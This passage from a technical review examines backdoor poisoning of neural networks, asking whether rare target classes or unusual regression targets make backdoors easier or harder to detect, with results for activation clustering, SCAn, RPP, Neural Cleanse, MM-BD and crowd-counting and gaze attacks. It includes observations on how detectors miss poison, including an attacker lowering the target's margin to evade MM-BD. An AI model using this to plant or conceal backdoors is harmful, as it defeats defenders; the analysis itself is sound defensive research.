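The other detector, activation clustering, comes from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues. (This isn't the Chen group behind the face-recognition attack described earlier.) It also trains a network on the suspect data and collects the representations for each label. It compresses them to a few dimensions, then splits each class into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. As *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, k-means produces two clusters whether or not the class contains poison. So the defender needs a rule for deciding whether one of them is poisoned.

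A rare target should make the split itself more accurate when there is little poison. K-means searches for the split that most reduces the total squared distance between images and the centres of their clusters. If the clean images follow a bell curve, isolating 14 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 reduces this total more than cutting the clean images in half only when the poison is at least about 15 standard deviations from the clean centre. In a class of 100, a little over two standard deviations is enough for the same 14 images.

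Chen and colleagues suggest three rules for judging the clusters, and a rare target affects each one differently.

In their tests, clean classes split into roughly equal halves, while k-means put over 99% of the poison in a separate cluster from the clean data. The relative size rule therefore flags any cluster whose share of the class is smaller than the largest poison share the defender thinks likely. In the smallest CIFAR-10 class, 140 poisoned images would give clusters of about 59% and 41%, which look much like the halves of a clean class. With 1,400 poisoned images, the 90 genuine images would form the smaller cluster, so the rule would flag them instead of the poison.

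The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. A high score suggests that the class contains poison, whichever cluster is larger, so a defender could still use it to identify a rare class as the target. However, the defender then assumes that the smaller cluster is poisoned, and would remove the genuine images when poison makes up 59% or 94% of the class.

In exclusionary reclassification, the defender removes a cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data and uses it to classify the removed images. If the network gives some other label to more of these images than it gives their training label, the cluster is probably poisoned. This rule doesn't depend on the cluster's size. If the defender removes 1,400 triggered images, the new network is trained without the trigger and should classify most of them correctly, for example as frogs or trucks.

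But the rule could give false alarms in rare classes. If the defender splits a clean class of 100 images in half, the new network has only about 50 to learn the class from, and may give many of the removed images a more common label. If the defender removes the genuine cluster from a poisoned class, the new network sees the target label only on triggered images and may mislabel the genuine ones too, so both clusters could look poisoned.

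A reviewer can settle such cases by looking at the images, without assuming that the smaller cluster is the poisoned one. Chen and colleagues suggest showing the reviewer a mosaic of each cluster or the average of its images. In one of their MNIST examples, the images in a suspicious cluster labelled "0" were nines.

High poison shares are also a problem for detecting clean-label attacks. Under the simplified spectral score, clean and poisoned images would have scored equally when Pang and colleagues poisoned half of the target class, and clean images would have scored 16 times as high as poisoned ones when they poisoned 80%. This difficulty doesn't come from rarity, because the poisoned share was the same for large and small classes.

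### Testing for a mixture of two groups

A detector could instead test whether a class contains two kinds of image, without assuming which is more numerous. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents SCAn, a detector that works this way. It treats each representation as the sum of an identity, shared by every image in a class, and a variation, such as pose or lighting. SCAn assumes that the variation follows the same distribution in every class and estimates it from all the classes together.

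For each class, SCAn then uses a likelihood-ratio test to check whether a mixture of two identities fits the images much better than a single identity, and flags the class if it does. The test does not require the poisoned images to be the smaller group.

Sharing information across classes should help with rare ones, since 100 images are too few to estimate the variation well on their own. SCAn also needs a small set of clean images, and Tang and colleagues tried sets 1% to 10% the size of the training set. For the long-tailed CIFAR-10 set, 1% is 140 images, of which only about one would come from the smallest class. The 140 images could be enough to estimate a shared variation, but one image helps little in deciding which of two groups in the smallest class is genuine.

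The assumption that all classes vary in the same ways suits faces and traffic signs better than general photographs, because a ship and a frog vary differently. If some classes have many more examples than others, those classes will dominate the estimate of the shared variation.

Tang and colleagues designed SCAn to detect what they call targeted contamination attacks, in which the trigger works only on images from chosen classes. The attacker also adds triggered images from other classes with their correct labels, so the network can't rely on the trigger alone. This makes the representations of poisoned and clean images overlap, which defeats activation clustering. They report that SCAn detects both this attack and ordinary backdoors, but they don't present it as a solution for rare targets.

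One of their preliminary experiments seems to involve a rare target. It used the German traffic-sign dataset with class 0 as the target. In the standard numbering, this is the 20 km/h speed limit, one of the rarest signs, with about 200 training images. The experiment added between 200 and 2,000 mislabelled images, so poisoned images would have made up roughly 50% to 90% of the class. A plot of one poisoned network's representations showed the triggered images clearly separated from the genuine ones. This suggests that a detector can still find two groups in a rare target class, even if it can't tell from their sizes which one is poisoned.

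### Testing one image at a time

Some detectors test each image separately, so they don't depend on group size. RPP, the detector from Lin and colleagues, is based on the idea that a well-learned trigger keeps working under random noise, while the network's prediction for an ordinary image changes more.

The defender trains a preliminary network on the suspect data and records its predicted probability for every label. The defender then adds noise to the image, runs it through the network again and notes the largest change in any label's probability. RPP's score is the average of this largest change over several noisy copies:

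score(x) = (1/J) × Σⱼ maxₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + noiseⱼ)|,

where pₖ is the probability of label k and J is the number of copies, usually three. A low score means that the prediction is unusually stable, which suggests poison.

RPP sets its threshold using conformal prediction, which ranks the scores of images known to be clean. With 100 clean images and a chosen error rate of 5%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score. A new clean image from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so its score has a 6/101 chance (5.9%) of falling at or below the threshold.

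This limit on false positives doesn't depend on which label the attacker chose, but it applies to all clean images together rather than to each class separately. The smallest class in the long-tailed CIFAR-10 set is only 0.7% of the data, so RPP could flag every clean image in it and barely change the overall false positive rate.

The limit also depends on the inspected images behaving like the clean reference images. They may not, because the preliminary network trained on the inspected images but not on the reference images, and networks tend to be more stable on images they have seen. This may partly explain why the false positive rate in Lin and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 tests ranged from 5.9% to 29.6%, although the theoretical limit was 6%. When the reference images had the same uneven class sizes as the training data, the rate ranged from 3.0% to 12.4%.

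Lin and colleagues also claim that RPP is guaranteed to detect any poisoned image whose trigger exceeds a certain size. Their proof doesn't seem to establish this. They assume that the image's score is below a limit and derive the trigger size from that. This shows what trigger size a stable poisoned image must have, but not that every image with a large trigger will be stable. The experiments are better evidence of how well RPP works.

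### Common targets in uneven data

Most of those experiments used a common target, such as the digit 0 in the MNIST tests described earlier. For those tests, the table shows the true positive rate, then the false positive rate. ASSET trains a network to respond differently to clean and suspicious data. SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

| IR | Activation clustering | ASSET | SCALE-UP | RPP |
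|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.8% / 10.4% | 88.1% / 38.0% | 98.9% / 17.5% | 100.0% / 6.9% |
| 10 | 57.2% / 8.9% | 97.5% / 53.1% | 100.0% / 56.8% | 82.4% / 0.5% |
| 100 | 31.5% / 0.8% | 33.3% / 52.7% | 100.0% / 84.3% | 100.0% / 1.9% |
| 200 | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.2% | 100.0% / 6.7% |

The RPP figures come from a separate test with the same kind of attack and imbalance. The test used clean reference images with the same class proportions as the training data.

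**These results show how detectors cope with a common target in increasingly uneven data. They don't show what happens when the target is rare.**

Lin and colleagues say that SCALE-UP gives false alarms because the network is so biased towards the largest class that its predictions for clean images don't change either. The false positive rates fit this explanation well. At IRs of 2, 10 and 100, they are 17.5%, 56.8% and 84.3%, and the label "0" makes up about 18%, 53% and 92% of the dataset, so SCALE-UP may simply be flagging the clean zeros. If the target were a rare digit, those false alarms would have a different label from the poison, and a defender might be able to separate the two by label.

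The collapse at an IR of 200 is harder to explain, and Lin and colleagues don't explain it. The label "0" rises only from 92% to 96% of the data, and a stronger bias should give SCALE-UP more false alarms, yet it raises almost none. Perhaps nearly every image gets the same top score, so none exceeds the threshold. In the equivalent CIFAR-10 test, SCALE-UP still flagged 67.3% of the poisoned images and 54.1% of the clean ones.

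Activation clustering probably fails for a different reason. Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to the large difference in size between the poisoned and clean groups. When poison is only about 0.3% of the target class, k-means may split the clean images into two groups of similar size instead of isolating the poisoned ones, and the relative-size rule would then flag nothing. But the poison share hardly changes between IRs of 100 and 200, so the size difference doesn't explain why the true positive rate falls from 31.5% to 0.1%.

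On CIFAR-10, the true positive rate of spectral signatures against a patch trigger also fell, from 93.1% on balanced data to 29.7% at an IR of 100 and 0.1% at 200. If the poisoning rate was 0.3%, as in Lin and colleagues' other CIFAR-10 tests, poisoned images fell from about 3% of the target class to 0.3%. By Tran and colleagues' formula, the separation that guarantees detection would then rise from about 14σ to 43σ. A rare target lowers the required separation, because a few poisoned images make up a much larger share of the class.

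Imbalance also weakened RPP, though less than it weakened these methods. RPP's average true positive rate over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 95% on balanced data to 59% at an IR of 200.

### The one test with a rare target

Lin and colleagues also tested RPP on the CIFAR-10 attacks described earlier, which used a patch trigger to target small and medium-sized classes and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The poison shares below again assume that the dataset was long-tailed.

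| IR | Approximate poison share of the smallest class | Smallest class as target: true / false positive rate | Medium class as target: true / false positive rate | Largest class as target: true / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 99.4% / 7.3% | 93.9% / 3.1% | 96.7% / 3.2% |
| 10 | 11% | 93.4% / 10.1% | 96.2% / 3.3% | 96.7% / 3.2% |
| 100 | 43% | 99.9% / 2.9% | 99.3% / 1.5% | 100.0% / 9.2% |
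| 200 | 58% | 90.0% / 6.0% | 79.6% / 4.6% | 83.3% / 14.3% |

Rare targets were not consistently easier or harder to find than common ones. RPP found at least 90% of the poison aimed at the smallest class, even at an IR of 200, where poisoned images probably outnumbered clean ones. The last column is only a rough comparison because it comes from different tests, in which the other nine classes were all equally small.

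This is a little surprising, because we might expect a rare target to be harder for RPP. Noise that weakens the trigger should push the prediction back towards common labels, which would raise the score of an image aimed at a rare one. With a common target, the network's bias helps keep the prediction stable. In the noise test described earlier, where the target was presumably the largest class, the attack success rate fell to 77.4% on balanced data but only to 97.5% at an IR of 200. With a patch trigger this strong, the difference may be too small to see.

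RPP also needs a preliminary network that has learned the backdoor. At an IR of 200, again presumably with a common target, RPP found 72.2% of the poisoned samples using a network from early in training and 84.3% using the fully trained one. If a rare target made a weak trigger harder to learn, it would probably also make the poisoned samples harder for RPP to find.

A rare target might still help a defender who uses RPP, because the flagged images would be concentrated in one class. At an IR of 200, 34 of the dataset's roughly 11,200 images are poisoned. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 6%, RPP would flag about 30 poisoned images and 670 clean ones, so only about 4% of the flagged images would be poisoned.

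But if false positives were equally common in every class, RPP would flag more than half of the images labelled with the rare target and about 6% of those in other classes. If the target were the largest class, RPP would flag 6.6% of that class, which would hardly stand out. Lin and colleagues warn that false positive rates may differ between classes, so a defender would need enough clean images from the rare class to check this.

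Lin and colleagues didn't run spectral signatures, activation clustering or any of their other comparison methods on the rare target. Pang and colleagues tested rare targets, but only with detectors that examine the finished model. Running the 2018 methods on the same poisoned data, at IRs of 100 and 200, would show whether they start removing clean images once the poison share exceeds half.

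## Is a rare target easier to find in the trained model?

Someone who downloads a trained model usually doesn't get its training data, so they can't use detectors that inspect training samples. They can compute one statistic for each class and look for an outlier. This method has no direct equivalent for regression models, which have no classes. Uneven training data can make the largest class look backdoored, which might draw attention away from a rare target. The experiments on imbalance have only tested for these false alarms, using models with no backdoor.

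### The smallest pattern and the largest margin

In Neural Cleanse (2019), the defender takes a few clean images and, for each class, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give all of them that class's label. Most classes should need a large patch, but the target label needs only something close to the trigger, perhaps nine pixels for a three-by-three pattern.

If L_c is the patch size for class c, its outlier score is

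|L_c − median(L)| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median distance between the patch sizes and their own median. The constant makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations. The defender suspects a class if its patch is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

This works best when the trigger really is a patch. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, proposed a statistic that doesn't depend on the form of the trigger. (This is a different group from the one behind *Attack of the Tails*.) For each class c, they look for the largest margin by which the model can prefer that class to all others:

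r_c = max over x of [g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x)],

where g_c(x) is the model's logit for class c. The image x can be anything, including meaningless noise. The search starts from 30 random images, adjusts their pixels to increase the margin and keeps the best result, so the defender needs no clean images.

A backdoor should increase the target's margin because the trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, while real birds vary. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that fits every training image with a margin of at least τ. Suppose x is a clean image of class s and v is the trigger. The attacker adds v to a copy of x and labels it t, so the model must satisfy

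[g_t(x) + g_t(v)] − [g_s(x) + g_s(v)] ≥ τ, and

g_s(x) − g_t(x) ≥ τ.

Adding the two gives g_t(v) − g_s(v) ≥ 2τ. The trigger must contribute at least twice the minimum margin, because it has to cancel the evidence for the true class and then put the target label ahead by at least τ. This bound doesn't depend on how frequent the target label is. However, real models trained on uneven data may not fit every class with the same margin, and the argument doesn't cover clean-label attacks.

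To decide whether the largest margin, r_max, is an outlier, MM-BD fits a gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive numbers) to the margins of the other classes. With K classes and H₀ as the fitted cumulative distribution, the p-value is

p = 1 − H₀(r_max)^(K−1).

The exponent accounts for r_max being the largest of several values. MM-BD reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05 and identifies the class with the largest margin as the target.

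Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, which has balanced classes, and GTSRB, a class-imbalanced traffic-sign dataset. They trained 30 models for each entry in the table and counted a detection only if the method also identified the correct target label.

| Model | CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse | CIFAR-10, MM-BD | GTSRB, Neural Cleanse | GTSRB, MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor (false alarms) | 43.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% | 10.0% |
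| Single-colour patch | 76.7% | 100.0% | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| One altered pixel | 36.7% | 100.0% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| Blended patch | 33.3% | 100.0% | 63.3% | 100.0% |
| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 100.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 73.3% |

Neural Cleanse had only ten clean images per class on CIFAR-10 and one per class on GTSRB, so the comparison may understate how well it can perform.

Weak backdoors are harder for MM-BD to find. Wang and colleagues tested the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates of 0.4%, 1.5%, 6% and 25%. These must be shares of the target class, since a clean-label attack poisons only images from that class, which makes up just 10% of the dataset.

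| Poisoned images (calculated) | ASR | Models detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.3% | 1 of 10 |
| 75 | 65.1% | 6 of 10 |
| 300 | 88.3% | 8 of 10 |
| 1,250 | 94.1% | 10 of 10 |

Clean-label backdoors with rare targets would probably be harder for MM-BD to find too, but mainly because they are usually weak.

### False alarms from a dominant class

A model's bias towards its largest class could increase that class's margin without any backdoor. It could also make the trigger that Neural Cleanse finds for that class smaller, because a small patch may be enough to push an image towards a label the model already favours.

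Wang and colleagues tested this for MM-BD by training clean models on part of CIFAR-10. They kept 1,000 images in each of nine classes and more in the tenth, "truck". They trained some models with ordinary sampling and others with sampling that corrects for class size. They conclude that MM-BD tolerates moderate imbalance but gives false alarms when the imbalance is severe.

The "severe" imbalance here is mild compared with other experiments in this field, which use IRs of 50 to 200. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images of trucks, so the IR can't have been higher than 5.

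Yet on GTSRB, where the largest class has about ten times as many images as the smallest, MM-BD gave only three false alarms in 30 clean models. Wang and colleagues suggest that class imbalance may have caused these false alarms, since MM-BD gave none on CIFAR-100, which is balanced. But a difference of three could easily be chance.

MM-BD may have worked on GTSRB despite its higher IR because GTSRB has a dozen or so large classes of similar size, so none of them should stand out. In the truck experiment, one class was larger than all the others. If this difference is the reason, the IR alone is a poor guide to the risk of false alarms. The step datasets used by Lin and colleagues, with one huge class and nine small ones, should then cause more false alarms than a long-tailed dataset with the same IR. In the long-tailed CIFAR-10 set with an IR of 50, the largest class is only about one and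 a half times the size of the second largest.

Imbalance may also explain MM-BD's successes, because a dirty-label attack adds images to the target class and MM-BD may be detecting the larger class rather than the backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested this with a poisoned training set in which every class had 4,000 images. The p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, far below the threshold, so the backdoor can produce an outlier even when the classes are the same size.

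The 4,000 images in the target class probably include the poisoned ones. If so, that class had fewer clean images than any other, which makes it slightly closer to a rare target, but its label was as common as the others. There was also only one test, so the result doesn't show how the p-value changes as the label becomes rarer.

### Later work on imbalance

In *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted MM-BD to networks whose units send discrete pulses over time. Their detector measures margins in time-averaged membrane potential, the charge that builds up in a unit before it fires. They report that imbalance doesn't affect the detector.

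The evidence for this is narrow. Li and colleagues trained clean models on recordings of hand gestures, with 90 samples in most classes and a growing number in one. They say giving one class more than twice as many samples as the others is impractical because accuracy drops sharply, and their test seems to stop at about that ratio. But people train image models on much more uneven data. The experiment also had no backdoored models, so it can't show whether the detector still finds a backdoor when the data is uneven.

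*Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2023) treats backdoors and class imbalance as two causes of the same problem, a model that is overconfident about one class. It adapts a backdoor defence to correct the bias of a model trained on imbalanced data. Lin and colleagues cite what appears to be the 2025 journal version to support their view that imbalance makes defences less reliable.

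The method caps the model's internal activations without changing its weights. In the version for backdoors, the defender chooses caps that reduce each class's largest margin while keeping the logits for a small set of clean images close to their original values. The version for imbalance lets those logits change and instead rewards correct labels on a small balanced set. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images for models with no backdoor. In these step datasets, half of the classes are large and half are small.

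| Training data | No correction | Backdoor version | Imbalance version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed, IR 10 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| Long-tailed, IR 100 | 73.4% | 72.6% | 81.0% |
| Step, IR 10 | 86.1% | 86.1% | 88.2% |
| Step, IR 100 | 67.9% | 67.6% | 77.4% |

These results are weak evidence that imbalance distorts margins. When Wang, Miller and Kesidis removed only the margin penalty, accuracy was still 80.1%, compared with 80.8% at the best setting, so most of the improvement came from adjusting the ceilings on balanced data. The penalty did shift some accuracy from the largest class to the smallest, which fits their account better. But they didn't test whether imbalance makes backdoors harder to detect, so their work supports Lin and colleagues only indirectly.

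If MM-BD flags a class, the defender could investigate by running the model on a few clean images from every class. Class imbalance changes how a model labels clean images, while a successful backdoor mostly does not. The alarm is more likely to come from imbalance if the model also mislabels many clean images as the flagged class. A backdoor is the better explanation if the model seldom predicts that class on clean images but can still reach a very large margin for it.

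### Would a rare target stand out or be hidden?

A rare target could be easier or harder to find. It should stand out, because a model would not normally be extremely confident about a class with few training images. However, the largest class may already have such an extreme margin that the target is no longer the outlier.

MM-BD and Neural Cleanse can't take full advantage of the first effect because they compare each class with the others, not with what we would expect for a class of its size. If a rare class starts with a small margin, the backdoor has to raise that margin further before the class stands out. To account for class size, a defender would need to know roughly how common each label was in training. A defender who has only the model might estimate this from its mistakes on clean images.

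An example with invented margins shows how the second effect could work. Eight of a model's ten classes have margins of 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12. The other two are the largest class and the rare target.

| Invented example | Margin, largest class | Margin, rare target | p-value | Class MM-BD names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor only | 10 | 20 | Below one in a billion | Target |
| Imbalance only | 24 | 10 | Below one in a billion | Largest class |
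| Both | 24 | 20 | About 0.003 | Largest class |

In the last row, MM-BD still raises an alarm but flags the wrong class. A defender who then looks for signs of imbalance will find them and may decide that the model is safe. The p-value is also much higher than in the other rows, because the target's large margin is now part of the group used to define "normal". With less extreme margins, the alarm could disappear.

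The defender could exclude the largest class and rerun the test on the remaining nine. In this example, the target would then stand out clearly, but on long-tailed data the second-largest class might cause another false alarm.

Two experiments by Wang and colleagues show that changing the margins of individual classes can make MM-BD give the wrong result, although neither used uneven data. In the first, they trained a clean model to have an unusually large margin for "truck". Its accuracy was normal (91.4%), but MM-BD flagged it as backdoored (p = 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹). In the second, an attacker who controlled training lowered the target's margin and raised the others. The backdoor still worked 96.0% of the time, but MM-BD missed it (p = 0.34). Imbalance might raise the largest class's margin in a similar way to the first experiment, but in the second the attacker lowered the target's margin deliberately.

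None of these studies directly tests either prediction. Pang and colleagues ran detectors on trained models with rare targets, but their attacker controls training, so the results can't isolate the effect of rarity.

The traffic-sign results offer some indirect evidence. Wang and colleagues picked the targets at random, and nearly half of the 43 sign classes have fewer than 500 training images, while the largest have more than 2,000. Even if they picked only ten targets, the chance that none was one of these smaller classes is about 0.3%. MM-BD found every backdoor that used a single altered pixel or a blended patch, so it almost certainly found some whose target class was originally small.

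So a small target class is unlikely to reliably hide a backdoor from MM-BD. But Wang and colleagues chose the number of poisoned images to make the attacks strong, which may have made some rare labels fairly common. GTSRB also has no dominant class that could hide the target. A direct test would plant the same backdoor in a dataset with one very large class, aim it at a small class and report the margin of every class, with clean models trained on the same class sizes for comparison.

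## Does an unusual target value weaken a backdoor in regression?

An unusual target value usually makes a regression backdoor less exact, mainly because the trigger has to move the output further. It doesn't seem to make the trigger much harder to learn. In a crowd-counting attack with several different targets, the backdoor moved the predicted count roughly the same share of the way to most of them. Backdoors in student projects have also moved predictions to within half a degree of gaze directions that never occur in the clean data.

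### Rarity on a continuous scale

Counting exact labels is a poor test of whether a target value is rare, because examples with nearby labels teach the model about it too. *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression* (2021) deals with this by smoothing the counts. Each training label yᵢ adds to the density at a value t according to how close the two are:

density(t) = (1/N) × Σᵢ k(t, yᵢ),

where N is the number of training examples and k is a weight that shrinks as the gap between t and yᵢ grows. A target value is rare if the density there is low. An age of 97 can have a fairly high density in a set of portraits that includes nobody of that age, as long as many people are 95 or 96.

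Labels are usually sparser towards the ends of the scale, so a rare target value also tends to be far from the average. Rarity and distance could affect a backdoor differently. If the target is rare, few clean examples lie near it, so poisoned examples make up most of the labels there, as they do in a rare class. If the target is far from the average, the trigger has to move the output further. Ordinary class labels have no equivalent of this distance.

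Success also has to be defined differently in regression, because a prediction almost never equals the target exactly. Researchers report the average error relative to the target, or count predictions within some tolerance of it, such as 5°, as successes. Some predictions will fall within the tolerance even without a backdoor, especially if the target is a common value, so the success rate still needs the base-rate correction.

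### The pull towards ordinary values

Suppose a model has partly learned a trigger. Its prediction for a triggered input is then a mixture of its normal prediction, f, and the target value, t:

prediction = (1 − w) × f + w × t.

The weight w is 0 if the model ignores the trigger and 1 if the trigger takes over completely. Subtracting t gives the remaining error:

|prediction − t| = (1 − w) × |f − t|.

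With w = 0.9, the model misses the target gaze by 3° when the target is 30° from its normal prediction and by 0.5° when the target is 5° away, even though the trigger is equally strong in both cases.

This difference in accuracy can become a difference in success rate if an attack counts as successful when the prediction lands within a set tolerance of the target. With a tolerance of 5°, w must be at least 1 − 5/|f − t|, which is 0.5 for a target 10° from f, 0.83 for 30° and 0.95 for 100°. A partly learned trigger can therefore succeed with an ordinary target and fail with an unusual one.

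Targets near the mean of the normal predictions have an advantage because they are close to more of those predictions. If the predictions have mean m and variance v, their mean squared distance from a target t is v + (t − m)². With a standard deviation of 10°, a target at the mean is typically about 10° from a normal prediction, while a target 30° from the mean is typically about 32° away.

We would expect this mixture from a model that minimises squared error. If the model can't distinguish poisoned inputs from clean ones, its best prediction is the average of the two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. With absolute error, the best prediction is the median, which is the more probable answer, so the trigger should either work completely or fail, and distance should matter much less. Most crowd-counting models train on some form of squared error, but the gaze and head-pose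 models described below all trained on absolute error.

### A distant target gives a stronger training signal

The mixture formula doesn't tell us whether w itself depends on the target. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, derive a result that suggests a distant target could make the trigger easier to learn. They fit a linear regression without the trigger, then add the trigger as one more feature. The new feature's coefficient is

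β = xᵀe / xᵀ(I − P)x.

Here x records the trigger's value in each training example, and e contains the residuals from the regression fitted without the trigger. The matrix P projects onto the original features, so the denominator measures how much of the trigger those features can't explain.

Suppose x is 1 for the r poisoned examples and 0 for the others, and the original features are unrelated to the trigger. The numerator is then the sum of the residuals on the poisoned examples, and the denominator is r, so the coefficient is their average residual. If the poisoned labels are 30° above what the regression would otherwise predict, the trigger adds 30° to the output.

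Learning the trigger also reduces the total squared error by about r × d², where d is that average residual. The reduction is therefore 36 times as large for a target 30° away as for one 5° away, so training pushes the model much more strongly to learn the trigger. With absolute error, the reduction would be only six times as large.

Regularisation, which penalises large coefficients, brings back the pull towards ordinary values. With a penalty of λβ², the regression minimises r(d − β)² + λβ², and the best coefficient is

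β = [r / (r + λ)] × d.

The fraction in brackets corresponds to w. It depends on the amount of poison and the size of the penalty, but not on the distance to the target. In this simple model, a more distant target leaves a larger error in degrees, but the trigger still moves the prediction by the same share of the distance.

Granziol and Flynn also calculate how a poisoned linear model responds to new triggered inputs. Their inputs are random noise, half labelled −1 and half +1. The attacker adds a trigger of strength a to some of the −1 examples and relabels them +1, and these poisoned examples make up a proportion θ of the data. As regularisation vanishes, the average output on a triggered input is

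2a²θ / (1 + a²θ).

The output grows almost in proportion to θ while there is little poison, then levels off. The factor of 2 looks like a mistake, because it lets the average output approach 2 when every poisoned example has the label +1. A direct least-squares calculation gives half as much, a²θ / (1 + a²θ). This is again a version of w, and reaches 0.9 when a²θ = 9.

This result can't show whether rare targets are harder to reach, because the two labels are equally common and equally far from the average. In a linear model, the trigger also shifts every prediction by the same amount, so it can't move different inputs to a single target value, as it can in a neural network.

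### Crowd counts

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting*, varied the target in a real regression task. A crowd-counting model estimates the number of people at each point in a photograph, producing a density map, and sums the map to get a total. The researchers blended a rain pattern into some training images and altered those images' density maps. They set the target as a ratio to the true count, so with a target of 0.2, the model should count 20 people when the rain pattern is added to an image of 100.

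They attacked five models that they trained on street photographs from Shanghai. The table shows each model's average ratio on triggered images when they poisoned 10% of the training set. The last column is calculated from the average of the five models, assuming a ratio of 1 without a backdoor.

| Intended ratio | CSRnet | BayesianCC | CAN | SFAnet | KDMG | Average | Share of intended change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
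| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 91% |
| 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 93% |
| 1.2 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.14 | 72% |
| 1.5 | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.49 | 1.43 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 89% |
| 2 | 1.77 | 1.75 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 81% |
| 3 | 2.54 | 2.56 | 3.05 | 3.03 | 2.48 | 2.73 | 87% |

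Sun and colleagues conclude that extreme ratios are harder to achieve, because what the model learns from ordinary density maps can override what it learns from unusually sparse or dense ones. They contrast this with classification, where they say an attack performs about equally well whatever the target. (That holds for strong dirty-label attacks, but the CIFAR-100 results on lamps and plains show that it can fail badly for clean-label ones.)

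The share of the intended change that the backdoor achieves, w, does not decline steadily as targets become more extreme. This share measures strength better than the miss, which is the gap between the average ratio and the target. The miss was 0.03 for a target of 0.5, 0.11 for 0.2 and 0.27 for 3. It equals (1 − w) times the intended change, so it would be larger for extreme targets even if the backdoor were equally strong for every target.

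The pattern is clearer for the targets below 1, which Sun and colleagues tested at four poisoning rates. These shares are also calculated from the average of the five models:

| Intended ratio | 5% poisoned | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81% | 86% | 91% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 91% | 90% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 83% | 90% | 92% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 93% | 92% | 93% |

More poison increased the share, but the target value made little difference. At 10% poison, the share was lower for a target of 0.2 than for the other three targets, mostly because of SFAnet, which had a ratio of 0.59. SFAnet's ratio was 0.44 with only 5% poison, so the lower share may be due to chance.

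An even more extreme target gave a similar result. Sun and colleagues tried to make CSRnet count only 5% of the people in a second set of photographs, which show denser crowds. At a 20% poisoning rate, the model counted 10% of the people, about 95% of the intended reduction. When the target was to count 20% of the people, the backdoor achieved 94% of the intended reduction.

An attacker who wants to hide a crowd may still care how far the model's count is from the target. At a ratio of 0.10, the backdoor has removed 90% of the crowd from the total, but the model counts twice as many people as the attacker intended.

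The targets above 1 are harder to compare because Sun and colleagues changed the method as the ratio rose. For 1.2 and 1.5, they added heads near the real ones in the labels, and for 2 and 3 they multiplied the whole density map. The rain also affected models with no backdoor, whose counts on triggered images ranged from 0.78 to 1.25 times the true number. That range is wider than the change needed to reach 1.2, so the low share in that row means little.

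Sun and colleagues also suggest that reducing a count is easier than inflating it. This was broadly true on the Shanghai street images, but not on a set of traffic photographs, where CSRnet reached 2.01 for a target of 2 but fell only to 0.39 for a target of 0.2.

We can only infer whether any of these targets is rare. The Shanghai street images contain about 124 people on average, so a ratio of 0.2 gives a typical image a label of 25, and a ratio of 3 gives it 371. But in a photograph of 500 people, a ratio of 0.2 gives 100, which is an ordinary count. It is unusual only because a dense crowd is paired with a sparse density map. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how far a trigger can move a prediction, but much weaker evidence about whether the number of labels near the target matters.

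### Gaze and head pose

Seven bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) describe backdoor attacks on models that estimate where a person is looking or which way their head is turned. The results appear to come from single training runs, but most of the theses used one fixed target value, which makes rarity easier to judge than in crowd counting.

Three of the theses used unusual targets. *Backdoor attacks on deep regresion models* (Coster, 2025) trained a head-pose model to report a head turned 90° to one side, which seldom occurs in the data. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Regression Models* (Vidican, 2024) used an upward gaze of at least 0.4 radians (23°), although nobody in the dataset looks upwards. The target in *Invisible Threats* (Bentsnijder, 2024) was about 100° from a clean model's predictions, so it was presumably absent from the data too.

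Other students chose more ordinary target values. The target was a head facing straight forward in *Manipulating Head Pose Estimation Models* (Gulyás, 2025) and a gaze straight ahead in *Full Image Backdoor Attacks on Gaze Estimation Networks* (Surdykowski, 2025). In *The susceptibility of deep regression models to imperceptible backdoor attacks* (van de Meene, 2024), the target was on average 11° from a clean model's predictions on triggered images.

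The table shows their dirty-label results. Head-pose misses are absolute errors in the head's angles, and gaze misses are the angles between the predicted and target directions.

| Thesis | Target | Poisoning rate | Average miss on triggered images | Success rate (tolerance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coster, head pose | 90° to the side | 2% | 0.39° to 0.57° | Not measured |
| Vidican, gaze | Upwards | 5% | 0.44°, 1.60° or 9.97°, depending on the trigger | Not measured |
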